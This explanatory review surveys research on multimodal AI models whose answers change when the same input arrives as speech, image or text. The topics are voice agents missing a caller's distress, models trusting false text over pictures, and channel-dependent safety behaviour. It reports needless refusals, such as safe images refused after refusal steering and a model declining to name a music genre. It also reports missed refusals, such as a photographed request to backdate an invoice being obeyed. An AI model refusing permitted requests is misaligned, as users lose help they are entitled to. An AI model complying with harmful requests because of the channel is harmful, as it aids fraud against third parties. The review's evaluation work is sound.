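Even direct questions about a speaker's accent or age often got wrong answers. Speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. For each speaker, GPT-Realtime-2 named the right accent at most once in 15 tries. In one case it placed an Australian voice in Italy and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. When older adults read lines written for a small child, GPT-Realtime-2 estimated a child's age in all 40 runs, although it had been instructed to go by the voice if the words conflicted with it.

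Recognising one property of a voice did not mean a model would recognise another. Omni Plus recognised the Indian accent in 13 of 15 runs but gave an adult age in only 2 of 40. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40 and mostly missed the accents.

### Telling the system to listen

Bartelds and colleagues then tried two additions to the systems' instructions. In the "attend" version, they told the agent to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. In the "override" version, they added that the agent must not end the call, approve the transfer or sign up the volunteer based on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity.

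The additions made the most difference at the bank. The table shows how many of the five frightened transfers each system did not approve.

| System | No addition | Attend | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the attend instruction, GPT-Realtime-2 also escalated three of the five calm transfers. It had become more cautious overall, but no better at telling the two customers apart. The systems did distinguish them under the override instruction, since every system still approved four of the five calm transfers. With so few calls, the differences between the systems could easily be due to chance.

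In the emergency callback, the systems mentioned the crying caller's distress more often, especially under the override instruction, but still ended 39 of 40 calls. This is better evidence than the yes-or-no questions that the systems can perceive distress without acting on it, because they brought it up during the call itself.

The results for the sarcastic volunteer were about the same as before. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live declined to sign up the caller in one run of five under each instruction. The other three systems either signed up the caller or delayed the decision, and delaying might be a sensible response to a sarcastic yes. None of the systems turned away the sincere volunteer.

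It is unclear why an instruction that worked at the bank failed in the emergency call, but the original prompts may be part of the reason. The dispatcher's prompt described a "short, routine callback" and did not mention sending anyone, while the bank's prompt concerned a transfer already flagged for fraud, where escalating is an obvious option. But the recruiter's prompt already included an instruction to listen for whether the caller's agreement matched their willingness, and that alone didn't help. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction to heed the caller's tone will work, and needs to test it on the calls in question.

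### When acting on tone is a mistake

With the override instruction, the four systems together stopped 15 of 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and 4 of 20 requested in a calm one. Suppose a bank adopts the instruction and one transfer in 100 is made under duress. If those rates held, and every coerced customer sounded frightened while everyone else sounded calm, the bank would stop about 7 or 8 of the 10 coerced transfers in every 1,000, along with 198 genuine ones, so only about one in 27 of the stopped transfers would be coerced.

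A call from a fraud department can frighten an honest customer, and someone a swindler has convinced may sound relaxed. Both would make the alerts less useful in practice.

Systems are also much worse at recognising emotion in ordinary conversation than in speech performed to express it. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* tested this with GPT-audio, an OpenAI model. The model correctly identified the emotion in up to 91% of sentences written and acted to convey one of six emotions, when given both the transcript and the recording. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, with seven possible labels, it was correct 54% to 61% of the time.

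Adding the recording to the transcript did not help with the television dialogue, where accuracy went from 59.7% to 58.0%. With a longer prompt that included a rule for resolving conflicts between words and voice, adding the recording lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%. When GPT-audio had the recording, each standard deviation of mismatch between the emotion in the words and the emotion in the voice raised its odds of an error by 15–25%, depending on the collection of recordings. This pattern was not clear for the other models. Choosing among seven emotions is harder than deciding whether someone is crying, so these figures don't predict errors in the emergency call. But they are a reason to doubt that 20 correct answers out of 20 on one synthetic clip would mean similar accuracy with real customers.

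How much weight tone deserves depends on what the system does in response. A second check on a large transfer only delays the customer, so many false alarms may be acceptable. Sending police to someone's home is a more serious intrusion, though ignoring a person in danger is worse still. Often the agent can ask another question. In most cases that would settle whether someone is really enthusiastic about a food drive, but it would not rule out coercion, since a customer under threat may keep insisting that all is well, as the simulated one did.

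### Pictures that contradict the text

The bookkeeper is more likely to see a picture conflict with text than a caller's voice conflict with their words. A client's email might give an invoice total as £1,540 while the attached photograph shows £1,450. The tester can't say in general which source should take precedence. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* gives a medical example, a clear chest X-ray with a report that describes pneumonia.

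Several models have a strong tendency to follow the text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models questions about images along with a passage that was true, false or irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the false passages so that each supported a particular wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. These are the results for questions about documents such as charts and tables:

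| Model | Image only | Image with false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate of the four models with the image alone but lost 33 points when the passage was false, so accuracy on ordinary questions did not reveal the problem. Telling that model to focus on the image instead of the text helped little, lowering the share of conflicts in which it followed the text from 16.8% to 14.2%. These models are now old, and the gap between Claude Sonnet and the rest shows that the weakness was not universal even then.

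Other studies have found models that favour the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) tested four models on reporting either what a picture showed or what its caption described. When the two disagreed, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy in reporting the caption than the picture, because they tended to report the picture instead.

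The difficulty of the question can also change which source a model follows. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025), the paper behind Megagon Labs' account, tested models on mathematics, science and picture-description problems whose text was altered to support a different answer from the image. The percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 points, depending on the model and the task.

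In general, the models followed the text on easy problems and relied more on the image as problems got harder. One task was to find the roots of a polynomial, the points where its curve crosses zero. The models mostly used the equation for straight lines and increasingly used the graph for curves. The roots were marked in red on the graph, so reading them off was easier than solving the equation. Following the graph here looks more like a reasonable choice of the easier method than a bias, but the model should still notice that the equation gives a different answer.

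Newer models also vary by task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gradually blurred the image or corrupted letters in the text, and measured how far each model's preference moved to the undamaged source. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved away from damaged text more than from damaged images. On 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six moved away from damaged images more than from damaged text, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

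The chart result is more relevant to the bookkeeper's invoice because the two sources gave different answers to the same question. In the arithmetic test, the image and the text contained unrelated problems, so the model was choosing which one to solve.

### Whether the model gives each source too much weight

A model behaves sensibly when it follows a clear document over a picture too blurred to make out. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) therefore compared four small open models with an ideal observer, a standard from research on human perception. This standard assumes that the picture and the document are independent evidence, so their effects add up when measured in log-odds.

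They first measured how far the picture alone shifts the model towards the document's answer (x_I, usually negative, since the picture supports a different answer) and how far the document alone does so (x_T). They then fitted the shift produced by both together:

y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T

For an ideal observer, both weights equal 1. If w_T is larger than w_I, the model gives the document too much weight compared with its own reading of the picture. Two LLaVA models did this, with w_T/w_I ratios of 1.32 and 1.23. Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced at 0.94, and InternVL3 gave the picture too much weight, with a ratio of 0.68.

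Basavaraj and Chandel also paired each conflict with its reverse. If one picture shows a cat and its document mentions a dog, the partner picture shows a dog and its document mentions a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times is following neither source consistently. Models gave the same answer both times in 28–41% of pairs. Tests that run the conflict in only one direction, as Deng and colleagues' did, can miscount some of these answers as following the text.

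When the document was accurate, all four models answered 92–94% of the questions about the picture correctly. When it was false, they replaced between 35% and 71% of those correct answers with the document's answer. Much of their original accuracy had come from the document rather than the picture.

### Whether the model reports the conflict

The most useful reply to the bookkeeper would be that the email and the photograph give different totals. Most of the tests so far made that reply unlikely because they asked for a single answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues let models answer "mismatch" and used equal numbers of matching and conflicting pairs, so a model that never reported a conflict would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored between 67.6% and 87.3% on the five tasks, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored between 49.6% and 58.5%.

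Another approach was to have the model answer from the image and the text separately, then compare the two answers. This raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% to 81.3% on whether two points in a network were connected, but lowered it from 72.0% to 68.3% on the polynomials. The method can only work when the model is fairly accurate with each source by itself, because otherwise a misreading looks like a conflict between the sources.

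Models do worse when the contradictory text is part of the picture. In *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which adds misleading text to photographs of places, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.9%. When asked which country a photograph showed, Gemini followed the misleading text 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 56.8%. Newer models may catch more of these conflicts, but a user has no reason to assume that two sources agree just because the model doesn't mention a conflict.

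### When a second channel helps

Adding a channel can improve an answer if the extra information is right. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on questions about everyday photographs, with and without added text. Its accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.8% with true passages, which is unsurprising because they contained the answer. False passages reduced it to 50.8%, while irrelevant ones lowered it by less than two points.

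In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) distinguished several ways of combining channels. They gave four small open models puzzles with a fact, such as "Bob is curious", and a typed rule, such as "Curious people are purple". The facts arrived as text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. Each condition had 1,000 puzzles, each with four possible answers. The table gives average accuracy.

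| Arrangement of the facts | Text only | Across text, speech and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in every channel | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| A different fact in each, any one of them enough | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| One useful fact, with distractions in the other channels | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Three facts, one in each channel, all of them needed | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Repeating a fact helped when the original was in a weak channel. Accuracy was about 10 points higher than with the diagram alone and 11 points higher than with speech alone. It was lower than with text alone, but nearly all of that drop came from two of the four models, which lost 11 and 12.5 points. The other two changed by less than a point. So the bookkeeper is unlikely to gain much by attaching a photograph of a question she has already typed, and with some models it might make the answers less accurate.

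Performance fell most when the necessary facts were spread over several channels, although Phi-4 still solved 79% of those puzzles. When the channels contradicted each other, the models did not reliably follow the one they handled best. Baichuan-Omni chose the diagram's answer 49% of the time, even though diagrams were its weakest channel in the test with distractions.

Wang and colleagues substantially improved the accuracy of three of the models on the puzzles with distractions by having them list the facts from every channel before reasoning from the list. Transcribing pictured questions before solving them had much more mixed results, so listing facts first may work best when they are short and simple, such as an invoice total. If the bookkeeper asks for the figure in the email and the figure in the photograph before she asks which to enter, she will see both £1,540 and £1,450, even if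 the assistant would not have mentioned the discrepancy.

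## Refusals and moral judgements that change with the channel

An assistant can understand the same request in two channels but refuse it in only one. Suppose a client of the bookkeeper photographs a handwritten note asking her assistant to backdate an invoice. The assistant would decline a typed version but complies with the photographed one, which is a missed refusal. Later the bookkeeper asks aloud how false invoicing works so that she can recognise it in a client's accounts. The assistant gives a needless refusal, although it has answered the same question in writing.

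Missed refusals can harm people who never used the assistant, while needless refusals deny the user help. The bookkeeper cannot predict needless refusals from her typed record. Testers have to measure both kinds of error, because a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers but would be useless.

### Why safety training on text may not cover speech and images

Developers teach a model what to refuse by training it on example requests and rewarding the replies they want. If most of the examples are typed, the training mostly adjusts how the model responds to the vectors that typed words produce. The model will refuse the same request in speech or an image only if the vectors computed from sound or pixels trigger the same response. Researchers can partly check this by looking for refusal signals inside the model.

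Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that models behave differently with images partly because developers apply most safety training to language and usually train vision encoders on pictures and captions from the web with little filtering. This is a hypothesis, because they compared existing models and did not train any with different amounts of safety training on images.

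Products also have safeguards outside the model. For example, OpenAI added separate programs, called classifiers, to GPT-4o's voice mode to block or rephrase certain outputs. A text classifier can check speech only from a transcript, so a transcription error can hide a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. Testing the model alone may therefore give different results from testing the whole product.

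### Safety scores by channel

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests, compares results in text and speech. OpenAI had software read its typed safety tests aloud, then graded transcripts of the spoken replies with its usual text classifier. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech, and answered 89% of harmless requests in text and 91% in speech. In six narrower categories of harmful request, it did at least as well in speech as in text.

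A model can have similar overall scores in two channels and still treat individual requests differently. With 89% and 91% of harmless requests answered, the model could have refused anywhere from 2% to 20% of them in one channel but not the other. Its decisions on harmful requests could differ much less, since both scores were close to 100%. But scores this high mean that the test was easy for the model, so it is weak evidence about harder requests. Grading transcripts also leaves out the tone of the reply, which could matter in a conversation about self-harm.

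OpenAI's newer voice models have no published comparison of this kind. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the voice model it replaced, using recordings from users who agreed to share them and prompts that OpenAI wrote and converted to speech. The table shows scores for four of the categories, where higher is safer.

| Category | Users' recordings: older model | Users' recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Written prompts: older model | Written prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
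|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |

OpenAI notes that the drop on emotional reliance is not statistically significant. The improvements probably look larger than they are, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a tester picks cases that one model got wrong, another model that is no safer overall will tend to do better on them, because it makes some of its mistakes on other cases.

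The card gives no scores for typed versions of the same prompts and no figures for needless refusals. OpenAI has the text of the prompts it wrote, so it could easily test typed versions of those. OpenAI says it transcribed the users' recordings and then generated the model's responses, so it is unclear whether the model received the audio or the transcript.

OpenAI says that when GPT-Live-1 passes a request to a text model, the result reflects the text model's safety training. Whether a caller gets a refusal may therefore depend on which model handles the request. The surrounding safeguards can interrupt a reply or end the call. OpenAI designed them to be on par with those for text, but the card contains no test of whether they are.

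The evidence on images has a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. The test compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't compare Astra's replies with its replies to typed versions of the same requests. Astra generally did better than Sol, but it could still be less safe with images than with text. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer legitimate ones, but the image test measures only the safety of replies, not how often Astra refuses legitimate requests.

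### Independent tests of refusals

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared replies to the same prompts in speech and text. Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text. The differences were fairly small, but they show that a tester can't assume speech is always the riskier channel. Toxicity is also different from compliance with harmful requests, because a polite reply can help someone commit fraud.

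Refusal rates varied a good deal between kinds of harmful request, and were higher for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations than for some other categories. The paper reports "comprehension-aware" rates, which matter in speech because a model that can't make out a harmful request is unlikely to carry it out. A tester who doesn't check comprehension could mistake a failure to understand the request for a refusal.

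Some needless refusals are of requests that have no typed equivalent. According to *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), GPT-4o declined to name the musical genre of a recording. This may be a side effect of OpenAI training the model to refuse other requests, such as generating copyrighted music. Comparing typed and spoken versions of the same question would miss this kind of refusal.

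The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. The GPT-4o study searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that can miss refusals worded differently. It also used a language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal, and that model can make mistakes.

Yang and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer moral dilemmas presented as text, as the model's own written description of a picture, and as the picture itself. In the larger of two sets of dilemmas, it refused 1.06% of the time with text, 1.03% with the description, and 0.51% with the picture. In the smaller set, which had 10,240 dilemmas, the rates were 0.55%, 0.91% and 0.06%, or about 56 refusals with text and about 6 with the picture.

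The drop is too consistent to be chance, but Yang and colleagues overstate the text rate by calling it high. They also turned off the adjustable safety filters to reduce refusals, so the rates don't show how Gemini would behave under its standard settings. Refusing to say whether one person should die to save five is also not clearly the right response. These refusals are evidence that the channel affects how often Gemini answers, but they are a poor measure of how often it would help with something harmful.

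### One dilemma as text, caption and image

The dilemmas come from a program that Yang and colleagues wrote to generate moral choices, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The program draws each scene in the style of a simple video game and includes the written dilemma in the picture. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same choices in three forms:

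- **Text:** the model receives only the written dilemma.
- **Caption:** the model describes the picture and copies out its words, then decides from what it has written.
- **Image:** the model decides directly from the picture.

The model could answer only yes or no, whether it was given the original text, a caption or an image. Including the caption helps separate two possible reasons for a changed answer. The caption contains more detail than the original text, so a change between those two suggests that the added detail mattered. If the answer changes between the caption and the image, which show the same scene, that suggests the change came from processing the picture directly.

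However, the prompt told models to include the consequences and the moral conflict in their captions, so in the caption condition they had a written analysis to work from, while in the image condition they had to answer at once. Some of the apparent effect of vision could come from skipping this analysis, much as models in Sun and colleagues' tests did worse on pictured arithmetic when they left out the working. Having the model write its caption and then decide with the picture still in view would help to separate the two explanations.

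One experiment varied how many people would live or die. With text, Llama 3.2 (90B) chose to act about 10% of the time when this would save one person and kill ten, and about 60% when it would save ten and kill one. With images, it acted 30–35% of the time whatever the numbers. LLaVA 1.6 (34B) acted about 10% of the time with text and almost always with images, even when acting would kill more people than it saved. The numbers had little effect on LLaVA's decisions with text either, so images changed those decisions without making the model any less sensitive to the numbers.

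Gemini 2.5 Flash remained sensitive to the numbers with images, and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models was more consistent than the smaller one. Misreading is unlikely to explain the main result, because every model's copy of the text in this experiment was at least 95% similar to the original. In a separate experiment that varied several features at once, GPT-4o-mini's copies were only 67% similar. That figure includes its refusals to copy the text, but its results in that experiment are still less reliable.

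Yang and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how particular features of a dilemma changed the odds that the model would act. A negative coefficient means the feature made the model less likely to act.

| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B), harming someone as a means of saving others | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harming someone as a means of saving others | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
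| LLaVA 1.6 (34B), the decision-maker benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

If features are coded in the usual way, as 0 when absent and 1 when present, a coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. When the harm was a means of saving others, Llama's odds of acting fell by about 34% with text and 21% with captions, but rose by 6% with images. When the decision-maker stood to benefit, LLaVA's odds fell by 16% with text and rose by 58% with images. About four-fifths of the change in LLaVA's coefficient from text to image came between caption and image, compared with about three-fifths for Llama. GPT-4o-mini's caption coefficient of −0.02 is statistically significant but lowers the odds by only 2%, because even very small effects can reach significance in a data set of nearly 72,000 dilemmas.

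Yang and colleagues compare the effect of images to fast, intuitive thinking in people, and the effect of text to slower deliberation. The results fit this comparison but don't show that the models think in these two ways. The models also answered less consistently when given the same image repeatedly than when given the same text repeatedly. Some of the changes between channels may therefore come from greater randomness with images rather than a different moral outlook.

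Not all the changes were clearly for the worse. With text, the models preferred to save people over animals, women over men, and the poor over the rich. With images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero. A model that no longer distinguishes between a child and a dog is worrying, but many people would consider it an improvement if it stopped choosing whom to save by sex.

### When a changed judgement is a mistake

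A picture can also change a moral judgement for good reason. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how acceptable an action was in a pictured situation and to say whether their rating depended on the text, the image or both. The rating depended at least partly on the image in about 82% of the 21,977 combinations of an action and an image (on the image alone in 10,309 and on both in 7,641), and on the text alone in the other 4,027.

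In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky, but the picture shows an overheated person in a public place in daylight and an older adult who looks concerned. An assistant that judged the action more leniently after seeing the picture would be using relevant evidence. The labels rely on people's own reports of what influenced them. The raters were English speakers from the US and UK, so others might judge some scenes differently.

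Models often failed to use the picture when judging actions. When Park and colleagues compared two actions in the same scene whose human ratings differed by at least one point out of five, the models put them in the right order only 53–62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing the image rarely changed a model's verdict, even when its explanation appeared to depend on what the image showed. A developer who rewarded identical answers with and without the picture would make this problem worse.

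*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' decisions in a written dilemma with their decisions in a matching scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The model plays an android that can shoot another android to get information needed to protect people. For nine of the 12 models, the decisions differed significantly at the 10% level, and all nine were less willing to shoot in the game. Seven of the nine differences remain significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for running 12 tests.

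The game scene adds dialogue and a storyline as well as pictures, so the channel alone does not explain these changes. Li and colleagues tested some of the additions separately on seven models. The table shows how often four of the models chose to shoot.

| Model | Text only | Dialogue added | Images added | Full game scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3% | 64.2% | 40.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 27.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
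| Gemma 3 (27B) | 38.1% | 6.8% | 26.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, a few lines of dialogue had practically the same effect as the images. Gemma responded more to the dialogue, while o3 and GLM responded more to the images. When Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts from the first person to the third, the decision changed significantly in 13 of 35 comparisons, in directions that differed between models. If a tester changed both the perspective and the channel at once, the effect of the perspective could easily look like an effect of the images.

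There is also no agreed answer to whether the android should shoot, so a different decision in the game is not necessarily a worse one. In *ValueGround*, Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by asking models about the values of people in 13 countries, where they could check the answers against the World Values Survey. For example, a model might be asked whether people in a given country would tend to agree that having children is a duty to society. The country and the question were always given as text, but the two possible answers appeared either as text or as a pair of images that differed mainly in which answer they represented.

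Across six models, accuracy fell from 72.8% with typed answers to 62.6% with pictured ones. Since guessing would score 50%, the models lost nearly half their advantage over chance. Some of the loss came from not recognising what the pictures meant, so Wang and colleagues also compared results on only the questions where the model had correctly matched both pictures to the written answers. Accuracy on those was 72.6% with text and 64.9% with pictures, so most of the gap remained. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.1 for Mistral 3.2.

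This is better evidence of a mistake than a changed answer to a dilemma is, because the correct answer stays the same. But a picture can only approximate an idea like duty. The matching test also gave models the written answers, which may have made the pictures easier to interpret than they were in the main task.

### Whether the speaker changes the answer

A voice assistant might understand two callers equally well but refuse or warn one of them more often. This is a separate problem from mishearing an accent. To test for it, researchers could have many people of different ages, genders and accents record the same request, exclude the recordings the assistant misheard, and compare how often it refused each group. They would also need to replay each recording several times to measure how often the assistant's response changes.

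OpenAI's safety tables for GPT-4o and GPT-Live don't break down scores by speaker, so a system could treat one group worse without lowering the average by much. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI had testers try to provoke failures with voices that sounded like children's and check whether the models would identify speakers or their sensitive traits. OpenAI reports later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes, but gives no failure rates.

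*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to hedge when users asked it to infer sensitive traits from a voice. The voice could still affect the other answers of a model trained this way, because the sound remains part of its input.

It may be right to treat users differently by age. GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and age-restricted goods when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. If a voice product made that prediction partly from audio, its mistakes could restrict adults or leave minors without those limits. Bartelds and colleagues found that GPT-Realtime-2 mistook older adults for children whenever they read lines written for a child, so an adult could lose access to legitimate help because of how they phrased a sentence. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-Live card whether the sound of a voice contributes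 to such a prediction.

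## What happens inside the models and whether training closes the gap

Asking a model the same questions in speech and in text can show that its answers differ, but not where inside the model the difference arises. Researchers can investigate that if the model's parameters are public. If they found that the model converts typed and spoken questions into the same internal form before working out an answer, the bookkeeper would have a reason to expect the same answer either way, even to questions nobody had tested.

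### Comparing two vectors

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes new vectors from those below it. These intermediate vectors are called representations. Each contains thousands of numbers, and researchers often compare two of them by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the bookkeeper's typed question produced (4, 3) while the spoken version produced (3, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96.

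Two vectors can be almost perfectly similar and still differ in the part that determines the answer. Here, if the later layers answer "yes" whenever the first number is larger than the second, the user will get a yes when typing and a no when speaking.

### Similarity and agreement in REST

Van Sprang and colleagues also examined representations inside the open models from REST. They computed an average vector for each of 1,000 photographs of objects and for each typed label. A model's similarity score was the share of vectors whose closest match in the other form was the correct one, measured at the model's best-scoring layer. They repeated this with pictures of the written labels. Models with higher scores tended to give the same answer more often across REST's text, image and mixed forms.

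This correlation is based on at most 11 models, several from the same families. A larger or better-trained model is probably better at both linking photographs to words and answering questions, and accuracy alone raises agreement because right answers match. Similarity and agreement could therefore rise together without either affecting the other. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest testing this directly by training a model to make its representations more similar and checking whether its answers become more consistent.

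### Finding the answer inside the model

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park tried to isolate the part of a representation that carries the answer. They used three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Each model answered 1,815 multiple-choice items from XModBench twice, once with the evidence as a sound and once as an image. The question and the four options stayed the same. Depending on the model and the kind of task, the two answers differed on 23% to 70% of items.

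Cho and Park recorded the model's internal vector at the point where it was about to answer A, B, C or D. They trained a simple classifier to predict from this vector which letter the model would choose, correct or not. The classifier gives each letter a score, and only the differences between the four scores matter, so it needs just three directions out of thousands. These three directions form what they call the Answer Subspace. At the last layer, this subspace was enough to identify the model's choice at least 93.7% of the time.

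They then removed those three directions from the audio and image vectors and trained a second classifier on what remained to predict whether the two answers would differ. Using just two directions worked nearly as well as using everything that remained. With those two, the classifier was right 64% to 72% of the time, weighting agreements and disagreements equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

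To find out which directions affect behaviour, Cho and Park added a push to the vector about three-quarters of the way through the model. They measured the push in standard deviations, which describe how much values in the subspace typically vary. One experiment compared pushes in the two subspaces. Another used items on which the model's two answers had agreed, and applied the push in the Answer Subspace for one channel or both. The ranges in the table cover the three models and two kinds of task.

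| Size of push | Answers changed: Answer Subspace | Answers changed: disagreement directions | New disagreements: one channel pushed | New disagreements: both pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–11% | 0–1% | 0–5% | 3–20% |
| 10 | 17–81% | 0–2% | 2–87% | 18–55% |
| 40 | 83–100% | 0–5% | 77–100% | 5–25% |

A large push to one channel's answer reliably made the model's answers disagree across channels. Pushing along the directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than pushing along random ones. So information that helps predict a disagreement does not necessarily help cause it.

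The experiment is weaker evidence about disagreements that occur naturally. In these cases, the audio and image vectors were typically two to three standard deviations apart in the Answer Subspace, while the most effective push was 40. A push of 2 changed few answers, and at that size, pushing one channel caused less disagreement than pushing both. The vectors for naturally disagreeing answers would also almost inevitably be separated in this subspace, because Cho and Park chose it for showing which answer the model would give. The disagreement could start much earlier, for example when the model fails to recognise a sound.

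Cho and Park acknowledge that the two predictive directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous an item is. The directions also can't serve as a warning, because the classifier needs the vectors from both versions of the question, and anyone who has run both can compare the answers. The experiment compared sounds with images, so it doesn't show whether the same explanation holds for typed and spoken questions.

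### Similar speech, different answers

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken questions, using synthetic speech and four open models. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% with text and 59.9% with speech. Most of the gap came from puzzles about who is lying in a chain of statements, where accuracy fell from 89.6% to 52.0% in a more detailed test. On navigation problems, the model scored 58.0% with both text and speech.

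In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of speech and text became similar in the middle layers, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when words whose vectors are close together in the typed version are also close together in the spoken one. In the last layers, how strongly the models favoured the right answer differed between speech and text.

Hsu and colleagues measure that strength as a margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor. Of 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 233 only when they were typed and 107 only when they were spoken. Over the last six layers, the margin was 0.14 higher for the typed version in the first group and 0.23 higher for the spoken version in the second. We would expect the successful version to be ahead by then, so these figures show where the difference appears but not why. They do show that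 similar representations halfway through the model don't guarantee the same answer at the end.

Weak similarity between speech and text vectors did not always come with a large accuracy gap. Qwen2-Audio's speech and text vectors never became clearly similar, and its accuracy was 43 points lower with speech than with text on a test of general knowledge, but only 2.2 points lower on BBH. A model that does badly in both channels can also have a small gap. Hsu and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors more like text vectors by giving them the same average and spread at the input, but its accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

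The researchers also changed the model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Attention was spread more thinly over speech, and in the late layers it typically took 3.7 times as many tokens to account for 90% of it. Concentrating that attention made the model favour one of two possible answers more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. So the experiment identifies something that affects how decisive the model is, not a way to correct its mistakes.

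Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected the model's answers to 61 of the 178 problems it had solved when typed but failed when spoken. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, or about 22 problems in 1,000, so the faster speech must have made other answers wrong.

### Refusal signals from text

Safety training on typed requests can leave a recognisable signal inside a model. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether that signal also works for images. They calculated a "refusal direction" by averaging the model's internal vectors for harmful typed requests it refused and subtracting the average for harmless ones it answered. When the model received an image, they measured how far its vector pointed in that direction and pushed it further the same way.

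Three open models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images. At most of the layers where the push was applied, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so some of what they had learned from text transferred to images. But they also refused many safe images. Gemma3 refused 96.4% of them when the push was applied at one particular layer.

The reason was that images of every kind tended to point towards refusal. Suppose harmless typed requests score −2 along the refusal direction and harmful ones score +2, but sending a request as an image adds 5. Harmless images then score 3 and harmful ones 7. Both scores are on the refusal side, so a push that amplifies the existing score moves both further towards refusal.

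D'Incà and colleagues estimated the extra amount from images of random colours, which have no subject matter, and subtracted it. Subtracting it separated safe from unsafe images much better. They report that their full method, which also adjusts the size of the push and acts only on inputs that seem unsafe, consistently made the models safer without making them less useful on ordinary tasks. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so they may have missed some.

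Before the correction, the refusal direction hardly distinguished safe images from unsafe ones. This fits the suspicion that models trained mostly on typed refusals don't apply what they learned to images. The evidence is indirect, because a model might refuse an image through some other mechanism. A developer who strengthened refusals without the correction could stop the bookkeeper's assistant from helping with a forged invoice, but also from reading most genuine ones.

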